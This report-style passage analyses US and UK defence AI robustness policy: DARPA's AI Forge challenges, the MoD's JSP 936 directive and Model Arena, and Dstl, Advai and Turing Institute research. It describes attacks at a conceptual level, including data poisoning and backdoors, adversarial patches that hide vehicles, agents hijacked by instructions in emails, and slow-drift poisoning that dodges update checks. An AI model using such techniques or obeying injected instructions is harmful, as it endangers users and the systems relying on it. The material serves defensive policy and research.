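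Mondaq calls the order a notable departure for this administration and attributes it to the arrival of new frontier models. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May after inviting AI executives to the signing.

Trump's approach is better than Biden's in one respect, because the new tests measure a dangerous ability directly. Biden used computing power as a rough stand-in for danger, so a developer with efficient methods could build a dangerous model below his threshold. But the public cannot see the new tests, and they concern what a model can do to other people's software. An agent could score well below the tests' threshold and still forward its user's files to a stranger because an email contained instructions to do so.

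The order gives NIST only a consulting role, although Davis Wright Tremaine suggests the new process may build on the centre's existing tests. The centre would struggle to take on more work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director left after only days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is filling in.

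Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff now report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could tone down findings to suit the industry, while others hope the link will bring the centre more money and influence. Outsiders can judge only from what the centre publishes. In August, Congress began asking why it had stopped releasing reports on how safely certain systems performed.

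The halt does not cover everything. NIST lists an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released on 14 August, and guidance on handling incidents during training and evaluation. On 24 November the centre released a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone compared with working without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on the draft by 22 February 2027. This guidance may help other testers, but a company choosing between two American models still needs the evaluation results.

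## The 2025 AI Action Plan and the AI Forge programme

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called, in one sentence, for a technology programme on AI interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. DARPA was to lead it, working with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities. The sentence, which DARPA quotes in a footnote to its AI Forge report, set no budget, deadline or target, so the agencies had to design the programme themselves.

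The agencies behind AI Forge designed it to address a gap they saw between companies and universities. When DARPA launched the programme, its manager, Matthew Marge, said that companies have huge models and computing power, while universities do deep research and train future talent. Work that needs the strengths of both is hard to do in either place. The agencies also argue that companies neglect many military problems because solving them brings no quick profit.

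### From a workshop to a call for projects

In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight leading AI companies, which it does not name in its report, and chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. They agreed on a list of problems, and on 1 June DARPA published it as 15 research challenges, five in each of the three areas.

On the same day, DARPA asked universities what they could contribute. Its request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), described one-year projects costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more, with several awards a year. Each university could send one response of up to eight pages within three weeks. DARPA asked about past research and computing facilities, and whether the university had ever signed a government-funded subcontract within 30 days of winning it.

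DARPA considers the nearly 130 responses proof of an "urgent, nationwide demand" for the programme. They are weaker evidence than DARPA suggests, because responding put a university on DARPA's list of interested institutions without committing it to anything.

### How DARPA and NSF choose projects

The nonprofit Riverside Research runs the competition. According to *About AI Forge*, a page from GovSignals, the company that operates the programme's website, each university may submit one five-page abstract per cycle, on one challenge. Riverside passes the abstracts to a Governing Council led by DARPA and NSF. The council invites some of the teams to present their ideas at a Pitch Day and then picks the winners. Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each winning university. Each winning team has 12 months to do the work and demonstrate the results to the council.

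A university with several strong groups therefore has to choose between them before DARPA reads anything, though its researchers may also join other universities' teams. In the first cycle, project budgets were capped at $1.5 million, half the upper figure in the request for information. This budget had to cover salaries and overheads but not computing, which teams estimated separately with no fixed ceiling.

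The companies are expected to supply computing power and credits for using their most advanced models. *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026) also shows them on a scientific advisory board. In return, they appear to get early software, a share in the intellectual property, contact with possible recruits, and DARPA's help with security clearances for their buildings. Defence and intelligence agencies contribute realistic data and examples of how they would use the results. DARPA has not said publicly how much any company has promised.

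### Compromised training data

The first robustness challenge is to build models that stay safe even if some of their training data is bad. DARPA wants researchers to state exactly what the attacker can do and at which stage of training. It suggests three lines of work: proving a limit on how much suspect files can change a model's behaviour, finding training methods that are less sensitive to poisoning, and testing for the effects of a backdoor when nobody can find the files that caused it. The goal is a set of tools for managing the risk without relying on clean data.

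Proofs of this kind already exist for small models. Suppose engineers divide a collection of pictures into 100 groups, train a separate model on each group and let the models vote. A poisoned picture belongs to only one group, so it can corrupt only one model. If 70 models label an image "lorry" and 30 label it "bare ground", an attacker has to change at least 20 votes to force a tie, which takes at least 20 poisoned pictures.

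The method is a poor fit for large language models, because each of the 100 models would have only a hundredth of the data to learn from, and users would have to run all of them. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed hardly grows with the size of the model, which makes the problem harder. Behavioural tests are a more realistic goal for one year, but TrojAI's detectors largely failed on the programme's later language models.

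### Opponents that adapt

A real opponent can try an attack, study the result and try something else. DARPA wants defences that change during this process, and it divides the work into two parts. The first is a detailed model of what the attacker knows and wants and how a multi-step campaign might unfold. The second is software that uses this model to recognise probing and respond in proportion to the risk.

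DARPA wants defences here to make attacks harder while keeping the system fast and useful for its operators, but it does not require complete protection. This goal is sensible because even an imperfect defence can greatly delay an attacker. For example, if one attempt in a million succeeds, an automated attacker making 1,000 attempts a second can expect to get through in about 17 minutes. If the defence recognises the probing and allows only one attempt a minute, the expected time rises to nearly two years.

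The attacker may get round the limit by spreading attempts over many accounts. The defence may also mistake an officer's burst of urgent requests for an attack and slow the system down when the officer most needs it. Nasr and colleagues' attacks on published defences suggest that a fixed defence will not last. The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaking results give more reason to hope that defences can make attacks harder.

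### Groups of agents

When several agents work together, an opponent who takes over one can use it to feed false information to the rest. DARPA asks for communication rules that still work when some participants are untrustworthy, incentives that an opponent cannot exploit, and ways to find and isolate a compromised agent while the mission continues. The group should be able to complete its main task even when some members are compromised.

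Computer scientists solved part of this problem in the early 1980s. They proved that if the members of a group cannot sign their messages, the loyal members can be sure of agreeing only if fewer than a third of the group are traitors. Four drones can therefore cope with one traitor, but three cannot. Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, relax this limit.

However, the proof assumes that loyal members stay loyal. An agent built on a language model may change sides because of a message it processes, and if all four drones use the same model, the same message may turn them all. Using different models would help, but CAISI's red-teaming contest showed that some attacks work on more than one model.

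DARPA's ultimate goal is a group of agents that is "architecturally incapable" of being manipulated into a catastrophic failure. GARD began with a similarly absolute aim for single models, but its second manager had abandoned that aim before the programme ended. A narrower guarantee is more plausible. For example, ordinary software could enforce a rule that no agent can fire a weapon without a signed order.

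### Systems that keep learning

Most models learn during training and then stay fixed until engineers retrain them. Continual learning means updating a model from the data it receives in use. A drone's detector could learn to recognise new camouflage during a campaign, but an opponent who controls some of the drone's input could train the detector to make mistakes.

DARPA assumes that the benefits outweigh the risks, because periodic retraining is often too slow for a fast-changing fight. It offers no measurements to support this assumption. A cautious buyer might prefer a slower update that testers have checked, especially since the Pentagon's test manual requires testing to keep pace with changes to a model.

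The research has to find ways to distinguish natural changes in the data from an attacker's additions, undo harmful learning without retraining the whole model, and prevent slow damage. Slow damage is hard to prevent because each step can look harmless. If a safeguard rejects only daily updates that lower accuracy on a set of test pictures by more than one percentage point, an attacker who lowers it by half a point a day can reduce accuracy by 20 points in 40 days without having an update rejected.

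Comparing each update with the original model would catch this attack. It might also block a useful update, such as one that made the detector work in snow but slightly worse at summer scenes. Neither check would find a backdoor. Removing harmful learned behaviour is no easier, since TrojAI's teams could not reliably repair even language models whose training had finished.

A successful system would adapt to new missions throughout its service without picking up new weaknesses. On present evidence, this is probably the hardest of the five challenges, because it involves most of the difficulties of poisoned training data and leaves less time to deal with them.

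### Credible benchmarks

The last challenge is to measure robustness well enough for officials to base decisions on the results. DARPA wants an agreed classification of attacks, common measures of performance, realistic sets of tests, and a way to turn a red team's findings into tests that others can repeat. If the work succeeds, an official deciding whether to authorise a system will be able to trace its score to the evidence and defend the decision.

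Two of these requirements conflict. A fixed set of attacks gives repeatable results but soon goes out of date, as CAISI's agent-hijacking tests showed. A red team that invents attacks for each system gives more realistic results, but another team might get different results.

Testers could standardise the attacker's resources instead of the attacks. Each system might face, for example, 200 hours of expert work and a fixed amount of computing. DARPA hints at a similar approach when it recommends borrowing "stress-testing under bounded assumptions" from cybersecurity. Scores would still depend on the experts' skill, but buyers could at least compare products that had faced the same effort.

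A year's work could achieve more here than on the other four challenges, because even an imperfect shared test would be better than the incompatible tests researchers now use in fields such as object detection.

### What exists at the end of 2026

The first call for projects has closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. The programme's website lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results, and neither DARPA nor NSF has announced an award.

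DARPA promised to revise its list of challenges every six months, and it has already done so once. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* sets out the second list, which has nine challenges instead of 15 and adds a fourth area, AI assurance. The robustness challenges have gone from five to two:

- The first is to preserve a mission's integrity against adversaries who adapt.
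- The second is to keep AI secure and available through compromise and disruption.

The second of these could include poisoned data, subverted agents and systems that keep learning, but none of these topics has its own challenge any more. Neither do benchmarks, though some of that work may fit under assurance. The emphasis on availability is new, and it matters because an opponent who can overload a model or cut it off does not need to fool it. GovSignals promised the schedule for the next cycle on 23 October.

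DARPA and NSF have not published a total budget. If they funded one project for each of the nine challenges at the first cycle's cap, the projects would cost $13.5 million, plus computing. This figure only illustrates the scale, since "several" awards a year could mean fewer than nine. Marge's slides describe the agencies' contribution as "base funding", which leaves room for others to add money.

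### What companies' models make possible

Few university groups can afford to experiment on the largest models. TrojAI's language models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the programme's results may not apply to the systems agencies now want to buy. Access to such systems would remove an obstacle to research, particularly on adaptive attacks and groups of agents.

Credits are less useful for research on poisoned training data. They usually let a researcher send questions to a finished model, but a poisoning experiment requires training a model, often many times. Teams running these experiments will depend more on the computing power that companies provide. Companies also replace their models often, so a team may be unable to repeat its experiment a year later.

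A more serious objection is that the companies influence research into their own products' weaknesses and have an obvious reason to prefer projects that will not embarrass them. They helped to choose the challenges, they advise the programme, and DARPA told universities that company representatives might read their responses to the request for information.

The sponsors answer that the research is "pre-competitive", meaning it addresses problems all the companies share before any of them has a product to protect. Teams are also expected to release their work under permissive open-source licences, which would make it hard for a company to suppress a finished tool, but the licences don't affect which projects are chosen. Naming the companies and publishing what each supplies would help outsiders judge how much influence they have.

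### Whether one year is enough

At a similar competition in December 2024, a pitch day on AI and biotechnology, DARPA chose 42 projects from 77 presenters and made awards the same day. AI Forge will be slower because Riverside has to negotiate each subcontract after the council's decision. It could still be much faster than SABER, whose first known contracts began almost a year after DARPA invited bids.

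AI Forge's short projects are harder to defend. GARD's researchers had four years and did not produce the theory of deception that DARPA wanted. An AI Forge project is shorter than a doctorate, and its lead researcher has to commit only a fifth of their working time to it. One year is enough to build a tool or test an existing idea on a large model, but it leaves little time to rework an idea that fails at first.

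Marge replies that AI changes too fast for "multi-year, rigid government procurement". This argument has some merit, since AIQ's planned tests included a 2023 model that was already dated when the programme began. Universities can also submit revised ideas in later cycles, but these must match the challenges listed at the time. A team that started work on continual learning would already have to present it as something else.

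### Research for the armed forces or for everyone

The focus on national security limits who can take part. Only American citizens and permanent residents may lead projects. Other foreign researchers can work on them, even as technical leads, but they need government approval before the pitch phase. The restriction is considerable because many graduate students in the field come from abroad.

The sponsors expect wider benefits. Erwin Gianchandani, an NSF assistant director, said in the agency's announcement that the work would ultimately benefit "all Americans", and DARPA hopes to draw other AI researchers towards the same problems. Wider benefits are plausible for research on poisoned data and benchmarks, because a hospital that buys a model needs protection from tampering as much as an army does. They are less plausible for research that depends on military data or missions.

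AI Forge projects are unclassified, so outside researchers should be able to check the results, which they probably cannot do with SABER. Foreign armed forces will be able to use the published defences too.

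## The UK Ministry of Defence's rules for dependable AI

The UK Ministry of Defence relies more on rules than DARPA does, which pays researchers to make AI more robust. The ministry's rules require the people who buy and run a system to show that it is dependable enough for its purpose. The ministry set out its principles in 2022 and turned them into detailed rules in November 2024 with JSP 936.

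### From principles to a directive

The Defence AI Strategy of June 2022 was a plan for adopting AI across the armed forces. In it, the Ministry of Defence acknowledged that there was "no single overall owner for AI in Defence". Head office sets policy, and each part of the ministry pursues the kinds of AI most relevant to its work. Two central teams coordinate this work. The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit is responsible for policy, and the Defence AI Centre gives technical guidance.

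A companion policy, "Ambitious, Safe, Responsible", added five principles. Staff must consider a system's effects on people, make clear who is responsible for it, make sure those people understand it, guard against bias and unintended harm, and show that it is reliable. JSP 936, not the policy, explained how project teams should do this.

In the directive, "must" marks a compulsory step and "should" marks recommended practice. On robustness, for example, a team must tell the risk owner about every known vulnerability that remains in its system, but is only advised to minimise the openings for an attacker.

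Even the directive's compulsory steps are partly aspirational. In a cover note, the UK Ministry of Defence called the directive "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools did not exist yet. A team that cannot comply has to understand the resulting risk and plan how to comply. The ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years, which made the first review due by November 2026.

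The ministry refused to list acceptable and unacceptable systems. It argues that compliance depends on how a system does a task rather than on which task it does, so one team's targeting aid might comply while another's does not.

### Who is accountable

Each major organisation within the ministry, such as the army or the procurement agency, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. This officer makes sure the organisation has suitable procedures and people, but does not test or certify systems. Every year the organisation's board sends a statement, backed by evidence that auditors can check, to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants.

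The head of any project that uses medium- or high-risk AI must inform the senior officer. When a system passes from its developers to the unit that will use it, the senior officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk. Large or sensitive projects should also have an ethics manager and an independent check.

The ministry designed this chain of responsibility partly to stop blame from falling on whoever is operating the system. If a detector misses a lorry, the cause may be a labelling mistake made two years earlier. The directive therefore requires named people to be responsible for each part of the work, including the correctness of the training data.

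### How risk decides who approves a system

A team rates each use of AI by combining the likelihood of harm with its severity. The rating determines who has to approve it:

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the investment committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation itself, which may delegate the decision |

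AI used in weapons, or in novel or contentious ways, gets special attention, and teams must refer it to the central policy unit if the risk is high enough. If a system is causing severe harm or is about to, staff must halt its use or development until they can manage the risk.

A weakness of the rating is that teams base it on residual risk, the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. For example, an analyst who checks each alert may catch false alarms but will miss a lorry that never triggered an alert, and a tired analyst may approve alerts without looking properly. A team that is too optimistic about its safeguards will rate the risk too low. A more junior person may then approve the system, leaving senior officials no chance to challenge the assessment.

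The full method teams use to arrive at a rating is in Part 2 of JSP 936, the ethical risk toolkit, which is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page that accompanies the guidance cards produced with Dstl. One card, *The UK's AI Principles*, describes part of it. The assessment begins with five questions, the last of which covers how the system might fail, who would suffer, how people might misuse it and what harm might come from not using it. The team then identifies everyone the system could affect.

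Suppliers can learn more from a handbook that the Defence AI Centre published in 2026. The lawyer Tom Whittaker explains in *AI and Defence* that it contains templates for a "model card", which records a model's purpose, performance and limitations, and a "system card", which does the same for the equipment and setting around the model. The handbook's material on law and ethics was still in development when he wrote.

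### What a team has to show

JSP 936 does not prescribe a particular development process, but it sets requirements for each stage of a system's life. These are the ones that matter most for robustness:

| Stage | Must | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Define the operating conditions and performance targets; analyse the hazards that AI introduces | State how tests will demonstrate each requirement |
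| Data | Keep separate data for training, testing and independent verification; record where all of it came from | Collect the verification data separately where possible, and include unusual cases |
| Testing | Demonstrate performance throughout the intended conditions and at their limits, and safe behaviour beyond them | Give evidence that the tests covered enough |
| Security | Analyse threats, including poisoned data and misleading inputs | Minimise the openings for attack |
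| Use | Monitor the surroundings and the system's performance | Have an expert check output that supports important or risky decisions |
| Updates | Test both old and new behaviour | Make sure that staff understand any change in risk |

The ministry's ordinary quality and safety rules also apply. A team has to add any hazards from the AI to the safety case for the whole vehicle or network. It may also need to collect evidence from the start, because it can be hard to work out later how a large dataset was chosen.

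Many civilian products come with evidence of their performance, but that evidence may not apply to military use. A team that buys a civilian robot or vehicle must identify how military conditions differ from those it was designed for, and test how much its performance drops. The ministry specifically lists enemy action as one of these differences.

The directive, JSP 936, has much the same gap on deliberate attacks as the Pentagon's test manual. It requires a British team to analyse how an opponent could mislead its system, but does not explicitly require a red team to attempt such an attack. A careful written analysis might identify that a printed pattern on a lorry's roof could mislead the system without showing how often it would.

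### An aid for surveillance analysts

Suppose a team wants to buy software that marks military lorries in drone footage, so that analysts can find them faster. JSP 936 applies, because the ministry lists object recognition for surveillance among its examples. (Office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot fall outside the directive when their output carries little risk.)

The team first assesses the risk. If analysts use the marks only to decide which footage to watch, the team might rate the risk as moderate, and the organisation could approve the software itself. If officers later want to use the marks to choose targets, the team must reassess the risk, and the same software may need a minister's approval.

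Next the team has to set a performance target. The ministry suggests that where AI replaces human work, it may be enough to show that the AI does at least as well overall. An overall comparison can mislead, though. Say that analysts find 80% of lorries in any weather, while the software finds 90% in clear air and 50% in haze. If a fifth of the footage is hazy, the software's overall rate is:

$$0.8\times 90\%+0.2\times 50\%=82\%$$

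The software narrowly beats the analysts. If the unit then moves to a region where half the footage is hazy, the rate falls to 70% and the analysts do better. The directive offers some protection because it requires the team to test the software throughout its intended conditions and monitor whether those conditions still hold. But the team decides whether to treat a 50% rate in haze as a failure or as a limitation to record on the model card.

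The team also has to decide how much testing is enough. Suppose the target is to miss fewer than 5% of lorries in clear air. Software that misses exactly 5% could still pass a short test by luck. Its chance of finding all of *n* lorries is 0.95 to the power *n*, which first drops below 5% when *n* is 59. For a target of 1%, the software would have to find 299 lorries without a miss. These figures assume that each lorry is an independent test, so 299 frames of the same convoy would not be enough.

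If the supplier built the software on a public model, it must make a convincing case that this does not undermine confidence in the result. The supplier must also show that it has the people and experience to produce the evidence.

Monitoring is harder than the directive makes it look. The ministry requires it "at an appropriate rate" and leaves the method to the team. Analysts will notice when the software marks a tractor as a military lorry, but not when it misses a lorry. To measure misses, someone has to watch a sample of the footage that the software left unmarked, which takes up some of the time the software was meant to save. A unit short of analysts will be tempted to skip this work, and may not realise for months that the software has got worse.

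### The first year of the rules

By October 2025, 17 organisations, including the army, the navy, the Ministry of Defence's police and a steelmaker the ministry owns, had appointed a senior officer. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the ministry's summary of the officers' first statements, describes the work as being at a "formative stage". More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, while a few were not yet using AI.

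In their statements, all of the officers identified a shortage of qualified people as the main problem. This is serious because the rules rely heavily on judgement, and a risk owner who doesn't understand the evidence can hardly decide whether it is adequate. Some organisations also wanted more consistent contract terms, and the ministry warned of duplicated work where buyers lacked experience.

The ministry presents the year as a success, and appointing the officers was a necessary start. However, the summary omits how many systems teams assessed, their risk ratings, and how many were rejected or sent back for more testing. It shows that the ministry set up a structure for accountability, but not that its systems became more dependable.

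In a June 2026 report, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight areas of difficulty in applying JSP 936, including how to judge whether evidence is adequate. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, the researchers see the directive as a foundation that still needs better methods, guidance and organisational skills. The House of Commons Defence Committee had already noted in early 2025 that the ministry had missed several of its digital targets, according to the consultancy Guidehouse.

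In November 2026 a freedom of information request revealed that the ministry does not centrally track the use of AI in its policy documents and leaves staff to verify AI output (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*). JSP 936 requires any document made with AI to be labelled, but it does not require a central list, and it excludes low-risk office tools. The ministry may therefore be following its rules, but without a central list it would struggle to find every document affected by a fault in a particular model.

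### Faster buying after the 2025 review

The Strategic Defence Review of 2025 made AI and autonomous systems central to the Ministry of Defence's plans, and the pressure to adopt them quickly has grown since. In June 2026 the defence secretary, John Healey, and senior military and civilian leaders told staff in a letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), that Britain had to "adopt and exploit AI faster than our adversaries". The letter announced a taskforce for rapid delivery, whose projects include drone swarms. It also promised to develop a legal and ethical framework for AI, but did not mention the ministry's existing directive on the subject.

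The ministry has also sped up its buying. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) reports that the ministry has had a three-month route for buying software and AI since April 2026. Contracts worth more than £20 million previously took an average of 6.5 years to award. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the average includes contracts for much more than software, but three months is still very short for a buyer who needs to examine training data and test a model in unfamiliar conditions.

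In the CSIS analysis, Di Cooke supports faster buying but argues that the contracts are out of date. The ministry's standard terms on intellectual property deal with patents, designs and technical documents, but do not properly cover training data or a model's parameters. If the supplier of the lorry-spotting software went out of business, the ministry might be unable to retrain the software for a new region. Cooke recommends that a neutral third party hold copies of the data and parameters, and that suppliers disclose which other companies' models they have used.

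Cooke also thinks contracts should state what will trigger a decision on retraining and name the person who makes it. The triggers might be a measured drop in performance, reports from users, or a move to new terrain. Cooke wants money for monitoring and retraining written into each contract from the start, because otherwise a project can cut it when funds run short. This would close one of the larger gaps in JSP 936, which requires monitoring but does not guarantee funding for it.

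Cooke also cites a finding by the Defence Committee that people with AI expertise had little influence on purchasing decisions. The defence minister Luke Pollard (2025) said in *Defence*, a written answer to Parliament that October, that AI from outside suppliers had to meet the same standards as AI the ministry builds itself. But a buyer without technical help has no good way to enforce that rule.

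The ministry's most practical response is the AI Model Arena, a platform on which suppliers submit models for identical tests. The Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena* describes a pilot that can assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security. The platform went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*. Advai (2025), the company that developed it, defines robustness as consistent behaviour in "edge conditions" and treats attacks separately under security. This definition differs again from the one in JSP 936.

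In September 2026 the ministry opened an Arena competition for software to detect military objects from drones operating in a swarm. *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability*, the notice to suppliers, says the ministry will judge entrants on how their models perform rather than on written proposals alone. This is better than choosing the best-written bid, but the notice does not include a pass mark, so a model could come first even if every entrant's model fails in haze. The ministry intends the Arena as an early filter, with fuller tests before deployment, so its value depends on those tests going ahead even when commanders are in a hurry.

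### Should the ministry set a threshold?

The main criticism of these rules is that they set no threshold, a problem also found outside defence. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of 37 British and European documents on AI assurance in public services, found that the documents call for testing and human oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to suppliers and public bodies. In the study's experiment, leaving out disputed questions raised a system's reported accuracy. A team testing the surveillance aid could raise its reported accuracy in the same way by leaving out lorries half hidden under trees, with the plausible justification that even experts disagree about them.

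The ministry replies that uses of AI differ too much for a common standard, and on accuracy it is right. A rule that every detector must find 95% of its targets would bar software that raised analysts' success rate from 60% to 80%, but allow a weapon that misidentified one target in 20. The ministry also points out that some systems can tolerate individual errors if the overall result is acceptable. For example, when several drones pass over the same road, a later one may spot a lorry the first missed.

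This reply is a much weaker defence of having no common standard for evidence. Cooke proposes that the Defence AI Centre publish the minimum assurance it expects at each of the five risk levels. For a major risk, the Centre might require verification data from a separate source, a fixed number of hours of red-team attacks, and a repeat of both after any substantial retraining. The project team would still choose its own accuracy target, but it could no longer decide alone how thoroughly to look for failures.

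Minimum standards would have drawbacks. Teams might do only what the standards require, and small suppliers could find the tests expensive. The army has warned that governance "should not be overly bureaucratic". But the ministry already wants to explore ways to evaluate any model quickly for any task with the AI Security Institute, and fast tests are of little use if nobody has decided what result is good enough.

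Published standards would also help the ministry answer critics outside government. In October 2026 Iain Overton (2026), in *Britain's military AI revolution*, objected to secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, wrote that the new government had "doubled down on its ambitions for AI". The ministry could publish how much testing a detector must undergo without revealing how any detector fails. For now, two project teams could demand very different evidence for the same software.

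## UK defence research on attacks against AI

The Ministry of Defence relies on Dstl, its science laboratory, and on outside companies to find out how an opponent might make AI software fail. Project teams need this knowledge to ask for the right evidence. Dstl's *AI and data science* describes understanding and reducing such threats as "a key step towards deploying effective and reliable AI" on operations. Civilian departments and intelligence agencies support related work, notably through the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), which the government launched in November 2024.

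### Looking for weak spots in machine vision

Dstl's *Explainability for Vulnerability Identification in AI systems* (2022), a notice to suppliers, describes one project in detail. Explainability methods estimate which parts of an input led a model to its answer. A simple method covers a small part of a picture, records how much the model's confidence drops, and repeats this across the whole picture. If a detector fails to detect a lorry whenever its rear wheels are covered, an attacker knows to put a patch there.

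Dstl wanted researchers to use these methods to map the inputs that easily mislead a vision model, and then write rules to protect the model from them, whether they were malicious or accidental. A rule might make a robot slow down if a detection depends almost entirely on one corner of the picture.

The researchers had to study at least one object detector and one segmentation model, which labels every pixel in an image with a category such as road or grass. They also had to do some of the work with real cameras and at least one commercial robot. Dstl asked for controls and null hypotheses, which published studies of attacks on AI do not always include. The null hypothesis might be that the method finds weak spots no better than chance. If patches placed on the weak spots it finds fool a detector in 60 tests out of 100, and patches in random places do so in 55, the method has added very little.

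Dstl's method of choosing a supplier, which divided each bid's technical score by its price, was less well suited to research. A bid rated "good" on every criterion scored 70, just enough to qualify, and one rated "excellent" throughout scored 100, so the excellent bid would lose if it cost over 43% more. This is a sensible way to buy routine testing, but a cheap research project is poor value if it misses a serious weakness.

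The final report was due by the end of March 2023. Dstl required the supplier to publish all the research in open-access journals and conferences, and to report failed approaches as well as successful ones. The notice predates the research, so it describes the experiments' design but not their results.

### Patterns that make a van look like a tree

In 2020, the Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), which funds outside inventors on the ministry's behalf, began paying the company Advai to attack AI. The first projects covered vision and language models. Advai then worked with Dstl on adversarial patches that anyone can print, and by April 2025 it was finishing a second phase of that work, according to DASA's *Breaking AI to Make it Better*.

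According to Advai's chief executive, David Sully, the patterns could make a drone's software mistake a van for a tree or miss it. Advai can design them with or without a copy of the model. It can also make them resemble existing patterns, which matters because a garish sheet on a lorry's roof would attract the attention of any analyst who saw the footage.

DASA gives no success rates, distances or names of detectors, and its account is partly an advertisement for its own funding. A fair test would compare the printed pattern with an ordinary cover. If a detector found 90% of bare lorries, 60% of those under a plain tarpaulin and 50% of those under the pattern, covering the lorry would account for 30 percentage points of the 40-point drop and the pattern for only 10. The test should also include a detector that Advai did not use to design the pattern, since an enemy is unlikely to use the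 same one.

DARPA barred GARD's teams from inventing attacks, whereas Dstl has paid for new ones. A pattern that exposes a weakness in a British drone might also hide a British lorry from an enemy drone. This would be a good reason to keep the patterns secret, but a weaker reason to withhold every measurement of how well they work.

Advai later developed the AI Model Arena, the ministry's platform for comparing suppliers' models. Advai's experience of attacks should improve the platform's tests. Having a second company attack the same models would still be worthwhile, because any one team tends to look for the weaknesses it already knows.

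### Guidance cards without a scale

Dstl also helped to produce the ministry's guidance cards on AI ethics. An index of the cards, *Reliability*, lists separate cards on measuring reliability, robustness and security. *Measuring Robustness* tells teams to keep reassessing robustness as a system learns or moves to a new setting, but contains no unit or threshold.

*Measuring Security* says that a system has enough security when its protection is in proportion to its use, the consequences of failure and the likely opponents. It recommends several layers of defence, regular audits, continuing assessment of threats, and the ability to keep working or recover quickly after a breach. A team could follow all of these recommendations without measuring how often attacks succeed.

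Some of the cards' requirements would be easy to turn into measurements. The robustness card calls for a fallback when conditions are unsuitable. Suppose the lorry-spotting software warns analysts about haze, and the warning appears on 90% of hazy frames and 5% of clear ones. If a fifth of the footage is hazy, the share of warnings that are correct is:

$$\frac{0.2\times 0.9}{0.2\times 0.9+0.8\times 0.05}\approx 82\%$$

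If only 2% of the footage is hazy, the share falls to about 27%, and analysts will probably learn to ignore the warning. A useful card would include instructions for teams to report both error rates and the weather in which they expect to work. The cards' stated purpose is to start discussion within project teams, and they may do that well, but a risk owner can't use them to judge whether a result is good enough.

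### The Turing Institute's research questions

Dstl and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science, jointly set up the Defence Centre for AI Research. ITPro's *Government launches Defence Centre for AI Research* lists the centre's first topics as learning from small amounts of data, war games, managing multiple sensors, and ethics. The list, which is not exhaustive, does not include attacks on AI.

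The Alan Turing Institute's *Defence & Security Grand Challenge* (2024), a call for proposals issued two years after Dstl's notice, was entirely about attacks against AI. It offered £50,000 to £200,000 for projects of three to six months, as part of a longer programme with government agencies. Dstl had preferred applied work to proofs, but the institute wanted a theorist to lead each project and valued analytical solutions above experimental results. It also encouraged teams to report dead ends, which academic journals rarely publish.

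Several of the questions continue work that American programmes had begun:

- Can a buyer detect tampering from a model's behaviour alone?
- Do changes in a model's files show whether someone has fine-tuned it or planted a backdoor?
- Can a buyer check that a developer trained a model on the data it claims to have used?
- Which signals inside a model would help to reveal an attack as it happens? Earlier work for the programme had monitored only inputs and outputs.

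Compressed models matter to any military force that wants to run AI on a small drone. Engineers often compress a model by quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer digits. The Alan Turing Institute says the evidence is mixed on whether this makes models more or less robust, and calls for research to establish a formal relationship between quantisation and robustness.

A test that reuses attacks calculated for the full model can make the compressed model look more robust than it is. Rounding the parameters slightly changes which inputs the model gets wrong, so those attacks may fail on the compressed model, but an attacker who captures the drone can calculate a new one for it. This change in errors also means that a ministry that tests the full model cannot assume the results apply to the version in the drone.

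The institute also wanted a way to weigh a defence's benefits against its drawbacks in accuracy, computing, engineering effort and fairness. It had found academic reporting of these drawbacks "ad hoc and patchy at best".

These are good questions, but the projects had very little time to answer them. Bids closed on 2 September 2024 and the work had to end by 31 March 2025. Another year was possible, but funding for it was not guaranteed. TrojAI spent several years on the first question and still had no reliable answer for large language models.

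### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

LASR brings together universities, companies and government bodies. Pat McFadden, then the minister responsible, announced it at a NATO conference with £8.2 million from the government's Integrated Security Fund, as LASR (2024) records. The main partners have different jobs:

| Partner | Contribution |
|---|---|
| University of Oxford | Ten doctoral students at first, across five departments; research on supply chains and national preparedness |
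| Queen's University Belfast | Work with companies on AI-based security technology |
| Alan Turing Institute | Research for national security, including work it commissions from other universities |
| Plexal, an innovation company | Links with industry, from start-ups to large firms |

The University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership* also names the foreign and science departments, the intelligence agency GCHQ and the National Cyber Security Centre as partners. Plexal's announcement adds Dstl and the AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called. Dstl's role is unclear because only Plexal lists it.

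Plexal's *A public-private partnership dedicated to advancing AI security for UK national security* defines AI security as defending models, applications and connected systems against harmful actions by adversaries. This covers data theft, which GARD left out, and the ordinary software around a model. It does not cover accidental causes of failure, such as haze that makes a detector less accurate.

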